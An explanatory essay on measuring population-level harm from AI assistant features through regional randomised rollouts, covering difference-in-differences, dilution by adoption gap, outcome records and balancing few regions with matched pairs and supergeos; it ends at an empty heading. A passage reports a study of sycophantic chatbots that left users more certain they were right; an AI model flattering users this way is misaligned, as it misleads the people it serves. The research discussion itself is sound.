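# Regional randomised rollouts of AI assistants: measuring population-level harm when few regions are available

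## What a regional rollout experiment is and what it can measure

In a regional rollout experiment, a company or government makes a product available in some regions, withholds it from others, and compares what happens to the people in each. A region is any geographic unit, such as a state, province, or media market, that either gets the product or goes without it as a whole. Advertisers use these experiments to measure whether their advertisements increase sales, and public-health researchers have long run similar ones on whole towns and villages. The same design could measure whether an AI assistant harms a population.

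Suppose a company operates in eight regions and has built a companion feature for its assistant. The feature remembers the user, starts conversations and keeps up a friendly persona. The company picks four regions at random and switches the feature on there for a year. These are the treated regions, and the other four, where the feature stays off, are the control regions. At the end of the year, researchers compare hospital records of self-harm emergencies in the two groups. They count every emergency, including those of patients who never opened the app, because they want to measure the population-level effect, meaning the change in self-harm across everyone in a region that results from making the feature available there.

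### The logic of the comparison

Statisticians define an effect like this by comparing two potential outcomes for each region in the year in question. Y(1) is the number of emergencies the region would have with the feature, and Y(0) is the number it would have without it. The effect in that region is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers, because a region either has the feature that year or does not, so researchers in practice estimate the missing number from other regions. This definition assumes that the feature is the same everywhere it is on, and that switching it on in one region does not affect emergencies in another. When it does, the effect is called a spillover.

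Random assignment lets researchers use the regions without the assistant to estimate what would have happened in the other regions without it. An ordinary online experiment, or A/B test, splits a website's visitors at random. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (Liu, 2023) gives the example of a shop that shows a free-delivery banner to half its visitors and compares how many in each half buy something. With thousands of visitors, random assignment makes the halves nearly identical. With only eight regions, the groups can differ substantially. There are 70 ways, called allocations, to choose four regions out of eight, and in 30 of them the two largest regions land in the same group. Random assignment still prevents favouritism and makes the groups equal on average over all 70 allocations. But the company can run only one allocation, so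 much of the method concerns balancing the groups before the draw.

Each region in this design is a cluster, meaning a group of people whom the researchers assign together. A cluster can be as small as one clinician's patients. In a Kenyan trial of an AI aid for primary care, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the researchers randomised clinicians across 16 clinics, and each patient got whatever their clinician had. Researchers usually assign clusters because they cannot cleanly confine exposure to particular individuals within the group, a reason that *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) gives for algorithms in hospitals and schools. Assigning whole clusters reduces the effective sample size, so a study of eight regions with two million people each has only eight subjects for the purpose of random assignment.

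Because regions start from different levels, researchers usually compare changes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the treated regions had 200 self-harm emergencies per 100,000 residents in the pre-period, the year before the launch, and 214 in the year after, while the control regions went from 180 to 186. Comparing only the second year gives a gap of 28, but 20 of that existed before the launch. Difference-in-differences instead subtracts the control regions' change from the treated regions' change, 14 − 6, which gives 8 per 100,000. This correctly estimates the feature's effect if the rate in the treated regions would also have risen by 6 without the launch. If a large employer closed in one of the treated regions that spring, or its hospitals began to record self-harm differently, that could account for some of the 8.

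### What trials on individuals measure

Randomising people is far cheaper than randomising regions, and it provides hundreds or thousands of subjects. Two recent trials illustrate what it can deliver.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stay off AI assistants, for fourteen days in the treatment group and one day in the control group. All used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, and 84% said they used it mostly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after participants were free to use AI again, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The fourteen-day group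 also reported more in-person meetings and more social support. Their emotional state and wider psychological well-being did not measurably change.

This result is tentative for several reasons. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect they found was a third of that. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The treatment group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the control group $5.71, so the groups differed in more than their AI use. By the final survey, 26% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the treatment group, though estimates reweighted for dropout were similar. Of the treated participants who finished, 81% had complied fully, which if anything makes the estimate too small. Everyone in the study had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which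 presumably excluded the people most attached to it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the other trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 2,302 British adults one twenty-minute conversation with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied how the model advised them. The ninth, the control group, talked with the same model about a hobby. Right after the conversation, well-being in the eight advice groups was lower than in the control group, by 0.09 on a combined score (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). Two to three weeks later that difference was gone, and about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. By then, a similar share of each group,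 between 6% and 8%, had crossed the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety symptoms.

This trial kept about 95% of its participants, so dropout is not a serious concern. But participants had only a single short session with one model in one country, and they were not a clinical sample. A second model screened every reply and blocked those it classified as harmful; without it, 22 of the 2,302 people would have received at least one potentially harmful message. Because the control group also talked to an AI, the trial compares two kinds of chatbot conversation and cannot measure the effect of talking to a chatbot compared with not talking to one.

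### What trials on individuals leave out

Some of the people who gave up AI for fourteen days wrote about how their social lives had changed. In 7.7% of those answers, they described asking other people questions they would otherwise have put to AI. They asked relatives for recipes and brainstormed with colleagues. Those relatives and colleagues were not in the study, so any benefit they got from being asked was not measured. The corresponding loss when millions of people stop asking is not measured either.

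A little algebra makes the gap exact. Let y(d, s) be the rate of harm for a person, where d is 1 if that person uses the assistant and 0 if not, and s is the share of people in the region who use it. Treat people as otherwise alike. A trial on individuals compares users and non-users who live in the same society, so it estimates y(1, s) − y(0, s), with s the same on both sides. A regional experiment compares a region where a share s use the assistant with one where nobody does, and the difference in average harm works out as

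s × [y(1, s) − y(0, s)] + [y(0, s) − y(0, 0)].

The first term is the individual effect multiplied by the share of people who use the product. The second is the effect of other people's use on someone who does not use it. A trial on individuals holds s fixed, so the second term cancels out, however many people take part. Suppose that a fifth of the region uses the companion feature, that using it adds 2 emergencies per 10,000 people a year, and that everyone else's use adds 1 for users and non-users alike. The population-level effect is 0.2 × 2 + 1 = 1.4. A perfect trial on individuals would measure only the 2, and multiplying that by the share of users would give 0.4, less than a third of the true total. The second term can also be negative, in which case the trial makes the feature look worse for the region than it is.

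Several things could make that second term large. A crisis line that loses half its callers to chatbots may cut its night shift, so someone who has never used a chatbot calls at night and gets no answer. If confiding in an assistant becomes normal at a school, a pupil without one has fewer classmates to confide in. These are conjectures, and nobody knows how large the effects are, but people often have such effects in mind when they worry about AI and society.

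The two trials also followed people for only a few weeks, so a dependence that takes a year to form would not appear in either. Paying one person $40 a week to stay off AI assistants for a year would cost $2,080, assuming the person stuck to it. A company that delays a feature in four regions doesn't pay participants, though it forgoes revenue.

Trials with a few thousand participants are also too small to measure rare harms. If a harm affects one person in 10,000 each year, a sample of 2,302 people will contain about one case every four years. Most studies are smaller than that. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI access or were running them. The 16 studies discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Four treated regions of two million people each would produce 800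 such cases a year. A small increase might still not stand out, because regions also differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Compared with what

The effect of a chatbot also depends on what people would have done without it. Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the choice of comparison can change an effect's sign as well as its size, and that readers of AI research often overlook this.

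One of his examples is a study in *Science* on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. People discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one came away more certain that they were in the right and less inclined to apologise. In one of the experiments, though, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Few people have a friend who would judge them that way, and they are more likely to take a quarrel to a spouse or a co-worker, who may well flatter them more than the chatbot does. Tappin does not dispute that the study measured the effect of more versus less sycophancy, but he argues that it cannot show whether sycophantic AI leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be.

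He finds the same pattern in research on mental health. Patients who used Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for therapy, improved over four weeks compared with patients on a waiting list, but being on a waiting list may itself worsen symptoms. In an experiment on loneliness, people spent fifteen minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. The experiment had no group that spent the time with friends or family.

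According to Tappin, the correct way to measure chatbots' effect on society is to compare using them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. Researchers seldom know what that is, and mass adoption changes it. For example, the friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot too.

A regional rollout avoids this problem because researchers do not have to choose a comparison, such as YouTube or a waiting list, for people in the control regions. People there who would have used the companion feature do whatever mix of other things they choose. Their friends do not have the feature either, so they are free to answer a call. In the deactivation experiment, by contrast, participants gave up AI for two weeks while the people around them could keep using it.

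If a rival companion app is on sale in all eight regions, some people in the control regions will use it instead of the feature being tested. The experiment then measures the effect of adding one more companion product to a market that already has some. This is the effect that matters to a company deciding whether to launch. A legislator wondering about companion AI in general would want to know the difference between a country where such products are available in every region and one where they are available in none. For a given product or feature, that difference is its full-rollout effect. How close an experiment comes to measuring it depends partly on the adoption gap, the difference between treated and control regions in the share of people who use the product or feature.

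Zhao and colleagues observe that experiments which introduce people to AI will get harder as the number of non-users shrinks. Regional experiments have the same problem, because a company can no longer find eight regions without AI assistants. It can still run a regional experiment on a feature it hasn't released, since no region has that feature yet.

A regional comparison measures a feature's total effect but can't show what the feature replaced. If self-harm rises in the treated regions, researchers will still need the kind of evidence Tappin asks for, such as time-use diaries and records of online behaviour, to work out whether people gave up time with friends, therapy or television.

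### Where the design comes from

Geo experiments, as marketers call them, come from a measurement problem at Google. *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments* (Vaver and Koehler, 2011) described the method, and a company announcement with the same title (Van Alstine and Vaver, 2011) presented it to advertisers that December. Google could already randomise individual searches, but a person may search several times before buying, and a test on single searches cannot follow what that person does later. It could also randomise browser cookies, but people delete cookies and own more than one device. Assigning whole regions avoided both problems and required no tracking of individuals. For the method to work, the company must be able to confine the advertising to the chosen regions with reasonable accuracy, and somebody must be able to record the outcome in each region. The second requirement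 is why hospital statistics matter so much in the AI case.

Their analysis is a close relative of difference-in-differences. For each region they take the outcome before the test, y₀, the outcome during it, y₁, and the change in advertising spending that the experiment caused, δ, and fit

y₁ = β₀ + β₁y₀ + β₂δ + error,

giving less weight to regions with large outcomes, whose errors are larger. The coefficient β₂ is the effect per dollar. Set β₁ to 1 and let δ be simply 1 in treated regions and 0 elsewhere, and the equation reduces to a weighted difference-in-differences; leaving β₁ free allows for seasonal changes that scale with a region's size.

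In one experiment, an advertiser showed its search advertisements in half the regions for several weeks. Each extra click cost $3, rather than the $2.40 shown in the advertiser's account, because some people who clicked on the advertisement would have clicked on the free link anyway. In another case, shop sales stayed above normal for a while after the extra spending stopped, so the researchers had to keep counting after the campaign ended. Anyone measuring a slow harm would also have to keep counting after the experiment ended.

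Vaver and Koehler could use 210 media markets in the United States, and they found that grouping regions by size before randomly assigning them narrowed the confidence interval by about a further 10%. A small country may have only a handful of regions. In *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework*, Wang and Vaver (2017) acknowledged that the original method works less well, or not at all, when few regions are available, and much of the later work in marketing tries to fix this.

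Public health adopted the idea earlier and for a different reason. Some treatments reach either everyone in a place or no one. In 1945 the city of Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its drinking water, while nearby Muskegon did not and served as the comparison. The cities were not assigned at random, and each group had only one city. Later community trials assigned treatment at random and used many more communities. For example, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* covered 99 villages in Honduras.

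### Whether anyone has tried it on an AI assistant

No published study appears to have randomised access to a general-purpose AI assistant by region in order to measure harm, so this use of the design is still a proposal.

The most similar experiments are trials of AI farming advice. In Kenya, researchers are randomising villages to Farmer.Chat, an AI adviser for smallholders, in a trial that runs from November 2025 to the end of 2026. They chose villages over households to limit spillovers, according to the registration, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. Abate et al. (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, plan to assign 317 villages to one of three groups, which differ in whether local farm advisers learn to use a similar app and whether they actively introduce it to farmers. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and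 Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, use 240 villages in northern Nigeria to test whether AI advice helps more when it includes the uncertainty in returns on fertiliser. These trials show that researchers can assign an AI tool to whole communities, but they concern specialised tools and test for benefits such as better farming decisions. They also randomise hundreds of villages, whereas a company launching a feature by state or province might have eight regions.

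Companies may already be doing most of what a regional rollout experiment requires. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called phased launches an underused source of evidence, since a company often cannot give a new product to everybody at once and has to stagger it anyway. But companies usually don't choose at random which regions go first. If a company starts where demand is strongest, or where the regulator is least likely to object, the treated regions already differ from the rest before the launch.

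## What is switched on in a region and how harm is counted

The companion feature in the eight-region example was an easy case, because no region had it before the study. A company could also hold back a whole assistant, a new model version or a single safeguard. That choice determines how many people the study exposes, and therefore how large a change could appear in hospital records.

### Choosing what to hold back

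More than a billion people already use AI, so withholding a whole assistant would in most places mean taking it away from people who use it. Losing a product can cause distress that never having it would not. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 58 people whose AI companion, Soulmate, had shut down. The users compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate the companion on another chatbot. If a company removed its assistant from four of eight regions, similar distress there could make the assistant look protective in the other four. People in the cut-off regions would also still have other companies' assistants.

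A new model version is easier to hold back, because users in the control regions keep the old one. OpenAI instead began releasing GPT-6 worldwide in ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, to paying users first and to free users from the next day, according to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In a regional version of that launch, every user in a treated region would get the new model without having to choose it, so the study would reach many people, but it would measure only the difference between two versions of the same assistant.

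Companies can already switch single features on or off by region, at least when the regions are whole countries, though none of the following rollouts was randomised. When OpenAI launched dots, agents that go on working for a user between conversations, on September 29, it left out Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. British subscribers got dots in early December, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026). ChatGPT Health, which links the chatbot to a user's medical records, opened to Americans in July but stayed blocked in the EU, Switzerland and the UK, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* (2026). *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google blocked its agent Gemini Spark in much the same countries and gave no reason. In December the agent,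 renamed Gemini Tasks, expanded from six countries to 184 more markets but was still unavailable in Europe, according to *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026).

A feature may also change during the year. Memory starts empty, so a user's exposure to it builds up over months. Voice changes as companies update it. OpenAI connected ChatGPT's voice mode to plugins in September 2026 and gave it a new model in October. A year-long study of voice would measure the effect of everything the company released under that name during the year. Researchers can ask the company to freeze the feature, which makes the result easier to interpret but out of date by the time they publish it, or they can define the treatment as the feature with all its updates.

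A safeguard, such as a filter that detects suicidal messages and replies with a helpline number, should instead reduce harm in the regions where the company switches it on. If the safeguard works, people in the control regions face the higher risk because they don't have it.

### How access leaks

To limit a feature to four regions, a company has to work out where each user is. OpenAI restricts ChatGPT by location and by the country of the payment method. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, it warns that travellers may have trouble logging in abroad and that some will see an "unsupported country" error even after they return home. In a regional experiment, such errors would keep some people in treated regions from getting the feature. A virtual private network (VPN) masks a user's internet address, so someone in a control region could get the feature by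 appearing to be in a treated region. OpenAI notes that VPNs sometimes trigger a block, so a company can stop some of this traffic but presumably not all of it.

Restricting a feature to one state is harder than restricting it to one country. If the company checked location at each login, a person who lives in a control region and works in a treated one would gain and lose the feature every working day. The company could avoid this by assigning each account to the region where its owner mostly used it before the launch and keeping it there until the study ends. This would also fit the records better, since death statistics usually assign people to the place where they lived.

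No such rule keeps out rival products. Gemini Tasks books travel, makes purchases and calls businesses, and it is available to free users, so a region without dots may well have something similar. The adoption gap therefore depends on what counts as use. Suppose 26% of people in the treated regions use the companion feature and, because of leaks, 6% in the control regions do. The gap is 20 percentage points. If we instead count use of any company's companion, and the rates are 30% in the treated regions and 22% in the control regions, the gap is only 8 points.

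Researchers would need to survey both groups of regions to measure either gap, because the company's logs contain nothing about rivals and record accounts rather than people. Since October 2026, ChatGPT's phone apps have let one person stay signed in to two accounts.

### How the adoption gap dilutes harm

Let h be the yearly rate of some harm among people who don't use the feature, and suppose that using it multiplies a person's risk by 1 + r. Let p₁ be the share of people who use it in the treated regions and p₀ the share in the control regions. Assume for now that users would otherwise have had average risk, and that nobody's use affects anybody else. Then the rate of harm is h(1 + p₁r) in the treated regions and h(1 + p₀r) in the control regions. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by the control rate gives the proportional change:

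(p₁ − p₀)r / (1 + p₀r) ≈ (p₁ − p₀) × r.

The proportional change in a population's harm is roughly the adoption gap times the proportional change in risk among the added users, who use the feature only because their region has it. If the gap is 20 percentage points and their risk rises by 10%, the population's harm rises by about 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. (The exact figure is 1.99% if 6% of people in the control regions use the feature.) Whether eight regions are enough to detect a 2% change depends on how much harm already varies between regions.

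Harm from expensive features is harder to detect at the regional level because fewer people use them. If only 1% of people adopt a feature that comes with a $200-a-month plan, doubling their risk raises the region's harm by just 1%.

Added users will often not have average risk. If their starting risk is k times the average, the change is about (p₁ − p₀) × r × k, so at twice the average risk the 2% becomes 4%. Companion features probably attract people who are already struggling. Diel and colleagues cite a study of Danish high-school students in which those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier than those who did not. They also cite a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

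For a safeguard, k can matter more than any other factor. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. If half of a region's two million people use ChatGPT, the same rate gives about 1,500 people showing such signs, or 0.075% of the population. If their risk of self-harm is 100 times the average (an invented figure) and a new safeguard cuts it by a fifth, self-harm in the region falls by 0.00075 × 100 × 0.2, or 1.5%. By comparison, the companion feature needed 400,000 added users of average risk to change the rate by 2%.

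### Nobody knows the risk to users

The 10% in these examples is also invented, because nobody has a good value for r. In August 2026, Diel and colleagues published the most thorough review so far of the evidence on chatbots and mental health in *npj Digital Medicine*. They identified 3,137 articles and included 119. They write that "the occurrence rate and impact on users remain similarly unclear" for the psychological, relational and cognitive harms that conceptual papers propose.

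The empirical papers do not fill the gap. Of 29 studies on using chatbots for mental-health support, 18 tested how chatbots reply to invented messages. Such tests can show that a chatbot sometimes answers a suicidal person badly, but not how often real people receive such answers or whether they act on them. Of the review's 36 papers on emotional dependence, 19 only correlate chatbot use with symptoms at a single point in time. Another was a randomised trial with 981 participants. The assigned condition had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, as one would expect if unhappy people seek out chatbots. Six of the seven papers on "AI psychosis" (delusions that chatbots may reinforce) contain no new data.

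The evidence is strongest for harm to thinking and learning. Three experiments found that people who had used a chatbot to do a mental task did worse on later tasks, though nobody has followed such effects over the long term. Diel and colleagues left out papers on benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies they included, so the number of papers about a harm is weak evidence of its size.

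We can't get r from OpenAI's 0.15% figure either. It is the share of ChatGPT users who are distressed, and many of them may have been just as distressed before they started using it. A panel at the National Academy of Medicine similarly concluded that chatbots are probably harming people but that nobody can measure how much.

### Working back from the region to the user

In principle a regional experiment can supply the missing number, by running the dilution formula backwards. Advertisers do something similar with money. Chen, Doudchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Supergeo Design*, estimate the return on advertising as

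(sales in treated regions − sales in control regions) / (spending in treated regions − spending in control regions).

For an AI feature, the harm per added user is estimated by dividing the difference in harm between treated and control regions by the adoption gap. Suppose the control regions have 200 self-harm emergencies per 100,000 people and the treated regions, otherwise identical, have 204. Dividing the difference of 4 by an adoption gap of 0.20 gives 20 extra emergencies per 100,000 added users, which is 10% of the control rate.

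This recovers the effect on users only if one person's use doesn't harm anyone else. In the earlier example, a fifth of the region used the feature, and the population-level effect was 1.4 emergencies per 10,000 people, of which 1 came from other people's use. Dividing 1.4 by 0.2 gives 7, more than three times the true effect on a user, which was 2. The error grows when fewer people use the feature. If only a tenth of the region used it and the effect of other people's use were still 1, the answer would be 12.

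Advertisers can accept this. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who sees an advertisement may tell a friend about the product. If the friend lives in the same region and buys it, that sale is part of the return on the advertising. The 7 could be read the same way, as the total number of emergencies per 10,000 added users, whoever has them. That number is useful to a regulator, as long as nobody mistakes it for the risk of using the app.

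Applying the estimate at other levels of adoption requires another of Chen and colleagues' assumptions, that the response is proportional to the dose. They write a region's sales as R = Z + θS, where S is advertising spending, Z is what the region would have sold with no advertising and θ is the return per dollar. If harm is proportional to adoption in the same way, researchers can also correct for leakage, assuming no effects across regional borders. The experiment compared 26% adoption with 6%, whereas the full-rollout effect compares 26% with none, so the 2% becomes 2 × 26/20, or 2.6%. But harm may not be proportional. A crisis line might keep its night shift until calls fall below some level and then drop it, in which case the first ten percentage points of adoption would do no harm and the next ten would do a lot.

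The undivided difference between treated and control regions requires none of this, so it makes sense to report it as the main result and the ratio as a supplement.

### Where the harm would show up

Researchers also have to count harm in the same way in both groups. The company's own logs are unsuitable because they cover only users, and the control regions generate no logs for a feature they don't have.

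Deaths are the hardest outcome to miscount, but they are rare, and final figures usually appear 11 months after the year ends. Provisional figures come sooner, but some jurisdictions send in death certificates later than others, so a treated state that reports late could appear to have fewer deaths than it did. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025. Counts by state are available, and KFF's *Suicide Deaths* puts the national rate in 2024 at 13.7 per 100,000. At that rate, four treated regions of two million people each would have about 1,100 suicides a year in total, and a 2% rise would add 22.

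England publishes suicide figures every quarter, and those for the end of 2025 came out in April 2026, in *Quarterly suicide death registrations in England* (2026). The figures count deaths by date of registration, which an inquest can delay by months, so some suicides from before a launch would appear in the figures after it. An assistant could also affect the verdict, because conversations about suicide on a person's phone might persuade a coroner that the death was not an accident.

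Emergency departments provide larger numbers much sooner. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, reports that the US surveillance system receives records from about 83% of the country's emergency departments through state and local health departments, usually within 24 hours of a visit. In 2025, the 3,184 facilities that reported consistently recorded an average total of 13,889 visits a month for suspected suicide attempts. Because the total number of emergency visits fluctuated over the years studied, the researchers also reported these visits as a share of all visits. Between 2021 and 2025 the monthly number rose by 1.6% while the share fell by 7%, because visits for all reasons grew faster. An assistant that persuaded people with sore throats not to go to hospital would raise the share by reducing other visits, even if it caused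 no suicide attempts.

Good advice could also look like harm. Singichetti and colleagues mention a 2023 survey in which 9% of American high-school students said they had attempted suicide in the past year, but only 2% said an attempt had caused an injury that needed treatment by a doctor or nurse. Suppose those 2% all went to an emergency department and the other 7% did not. If a chatbot then persuaded one in fifty of that 7% to go, visits would rise by 7% even if attempts did not. That is more than three times the 2% change the researchers are looking for.

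Calls to a crisis line are even harder to interpret. About 19.1 million calls, texts and chats have gone to crisis centres through 988, the American suicide and crisis line, since July 2022, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. State figures come out monthly, and 988 Lifeline's *July 26 988 In State Monthly Report* (2026) appeared in August. But even with no change in distress, calls would rise if the assistant told distressed users to ring 988, and fall if people confided in the assistant instead.

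The regional breakdown of 988 contacts also has faults. The state reports mostly cover calls. SAMHSA, the agency that runs the line, explains in *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* that contacts a local centre does not answer in time go to a national backup. A count of locally answered calls therefore depends partly on staffing. The system generally routes calls by the caller's approximate location but texts and chats by area code or zip code, so a student who has moved may be counted in the wrong region. SAMHSA plans to route texts by location as well by April 2027. In a study that spans the change, some texts would move from one region's count to another's for reasons unrelated to AI.

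Fraud is far more common than any of these. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, and it publishes yearly figures by state within months. Reported losses came to $15.9 billion (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). But law-enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses (*Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, 2026). If an assistant that drafts complaints raised that share from 4% to 5%, reports would rise by a quarter even if fraud stayed the same. The FTC also added 70 data sources in 2025 (FTC, *Consumer Sentinel Network News*, 2026), and a new source that covers only one state would raise that state's count. Report counts can also miss real harm. The FTC found that the number of reports was stable in 2024, but the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money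 rose from 27% to 38%. A swindler who uses the assistant in a treated region may well pick victims in a control region.

Exam results suit the kind of harm for which Diel and colleagues found the strongest evidence. Almost every pupil in a year group sits the exam, so nobody has to seek help or file a complaint to be counted. Most school systems hold major exams once a year, publish results within months and can break them down by school or district. Researchers would want raw scores from exams that pupils sat without devices. Homework marks would be unreliable because the assistant may have done the work, and final grades can hide a fall in learning if each state moves its pass mark to keep the pass rate steady.

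Loneliness isn't officially recorded the way deaths are, so researchers would probably have to commission their own survey before and after the launch. They could then choose the regions and timing, and have results within weeks. By the dilution formula, if using the feature raised loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, a 20-point gap in use would produce a rise of 0.02 across the region. People absorbed in a companion may be less willing to answer a survey, and those who do answer may read the questions differently. When asked whether they have someone to talk to, some will think of the chatbot and say yes.

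For the companion feature, emergency visits are probably the best main outcome, because they are frequent enough to count and arrive within days. Researchers should commit to it before the launch. If they tested all six outcomes at the usual 5% level, and the outcomes were independent, a harmless feature would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false alarm.

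## Splitting a few regions into balanced groups

After choosing emergency visits as their main outcome, researchers can use pre-period records to decide how to group the regions. The eight regions in the example have so far been the same size. Suppose instead that they recorded 980, 910, 640, 560, 430, 390, 250 and 240 self-harm emergencies in the year before the launch, or 4,400 in total. These numbers are invented, and each region's count also serves as its name, so the largest is region 980.

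An even split would put 2,200 emergencies in each group, and a 2% rise in the treated regions would add 44. If the company chooses any four regions at random to treat, the groups' totals will usually differ by much more than 44 before treatment starts. At worst, the four largest regions are in the same group, and the totals are 3,090 and 1,310. The difference averages zero over all 70 allocations, but its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size in either direction, is 792.

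Difference-in-differences subtracts this baseline gap, but a large gap can still distort the result. Suppose self-harm rises by 5% in every region for reasons unrelated to AI. A group that started with 792 more emergencies than the other will gain about 40 more, almost as many as the 2% effect would add. Comparing percentage changes avoids this if the percentage rise is the same everywhere. It may not be, because the largest regions tend to contain the big cities, where self-harm may follow a different trend.

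Clinical researchers have the same problem when they randomise clusters such as hospitals or schools. *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials* (Ivers, Halperin and colleagues, 2012) cites a review of 300 such trials in which the median number of clusters was 21 and a quarter had fewer than 12. It also describes a trial of asthma education in which one arm happened to get more single-sex schools. Analyses with and without adjustment for the pupils' sex gave opposite answers.

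### Matched pairs

The simplest remedy is to sort the regions by size, pair each one with its neighbour, and toss a coin within each pair to decide which region gets the feature. Region 980 goes with 910, 640 with 560, 430 with 390, and 250 with 240. The two largest regions can then never end up in the same group. The baseline gap in any allocation is ±70 ±80 ±40 ±10, with one coin deciding each sign. Because the coins are independent, the variances add:

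70² + 80² + 40² + 10² = 13,000.

The square root is 114, about a seventh of the figure for treating any four regions.

When researchers have one number per region, sorting the regions by that number gives the best pairs. They usually have more data, such as several years of monthly counts. Chen, Longfils and Remy (2021), in *Trimmed Match Design for Randomized Paired Geo Experiments*, calculate a distance between every two regions from their past outcomes and choose the pairs with the smallest total distance. A computer can try all 105 ways to pair eight regions. Hundreds of regions can be paired in far too many ways to try them all, but an algorithm from the 1960s finds the best set quickly. Chen, Longfils and Remy suggest comparing weekly totals for an experiment lasting a few weeks and monthly totals for one lasting a few months, since totals over longer periods are less noisy.

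Public-health researchers have used matched pairs with about as few units as a company would have. Ivers and colleagues cite a trial in rural Tanzania that tested better treatment of sexually transmitted diseases in six pairs of communities. The trial's researchers matched roadside communities with roadside ones and islands with islands, and also took into account how many people had previously come to the clinic with such a disease.

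Even so, Ivers and colleagues rank matching below the other ways of balancing a trial. Pairs can match on measured characteristics and still differ in something important, as happened in a trial with ten pairs. And if one cluster drops out, its partner usually has to be left out of the analysis too. In the AI case, a regulator might order the company to switch the feature off in one treated region, and the study would lose a quarter of its regions. Chen, Longfils and Remy, who favour pairs, advise using at least ten because the statistical conclusions may otherwise be unreliable, but eight regions make only four pairs.

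### Combining regions into supergeos

Large regions are the hardest to pair, because few others are close to their size. The supergeo design of Chen and colleagues combines regions into larger units, called supergeos, that can be matched more closely. The regions with 980 and 560 emergencies total 1,540, which is close to the 1,550 for the regions with 910 and 640. The regions with 430 and 240 total 670, compared with 640 for those with 390 and 250. The company tosses a separate coin for each pair of supergeos, and every region in a supergeo gets the same treatment. The gap is now ±10 ±30, with a standard deviation of 32.

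To find such combinations, Chen and colleagues start from a measure of how badly the pairs match, called the loss:

loss = Σₖ (Zₖ₊ − Zₖ₋)².

Here Zₖ₊ and Zₖ₋ are the outcomes the two sides of pair k would have without the treatment. Researchers can't know these in advance, so they use pre-period outcomes instead. The loss is the variance from the matched-pairs calculation, with supergeos allowed as well as single regions. It is 13,000 for the neighbouring pairs and 10² + 30² = 1,000 for the two supergeo pairs.

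A computer then lists every set of regions that could form a pair of supergeos. If a pair may contain at most four regions, counting both sides, eight regions give 28 sets of two, 56 sets of three and 70 sets of four. For each of these 154 sets, the computer finds the most even way to divide it into two sides, and squares the remaining difference to get the set's score. Regions 980, 910, 640 and 560 score 100, for instance. The last step is to choose which sets to use. Let x_G be 1 if the design uses set G and 0 if not. The problem is to

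minimise Σ score(G) × x_G,

subject to the rule that, for each region, the x_G of all the sets containing it add up to exactly 1. This rule is the exact-cover constraint. Without it the computer could leave out an awkward region or use a convenient one twice. Mathematicians call a problem of this type an integer program, because the x_G must be whole numbers. For the eight regions, no permitted design has a lower loss than the two supergeo pairs above.

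Chen and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even if every set contains just three regions, so no known method is sure to find the best design in a reasonable time when there are many regions. Their solver took less than an hour for about 50 regions but could need weeks for the 210 American media markets. With shortcuts, such as concentrating on the largest markets and leaving well-matched small ones in ordinary pairs, it found good designs for all 210 in a few hours. A laptop can solve the problem for eight regions almost instantly.

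### Why perfect balance is a bad idea

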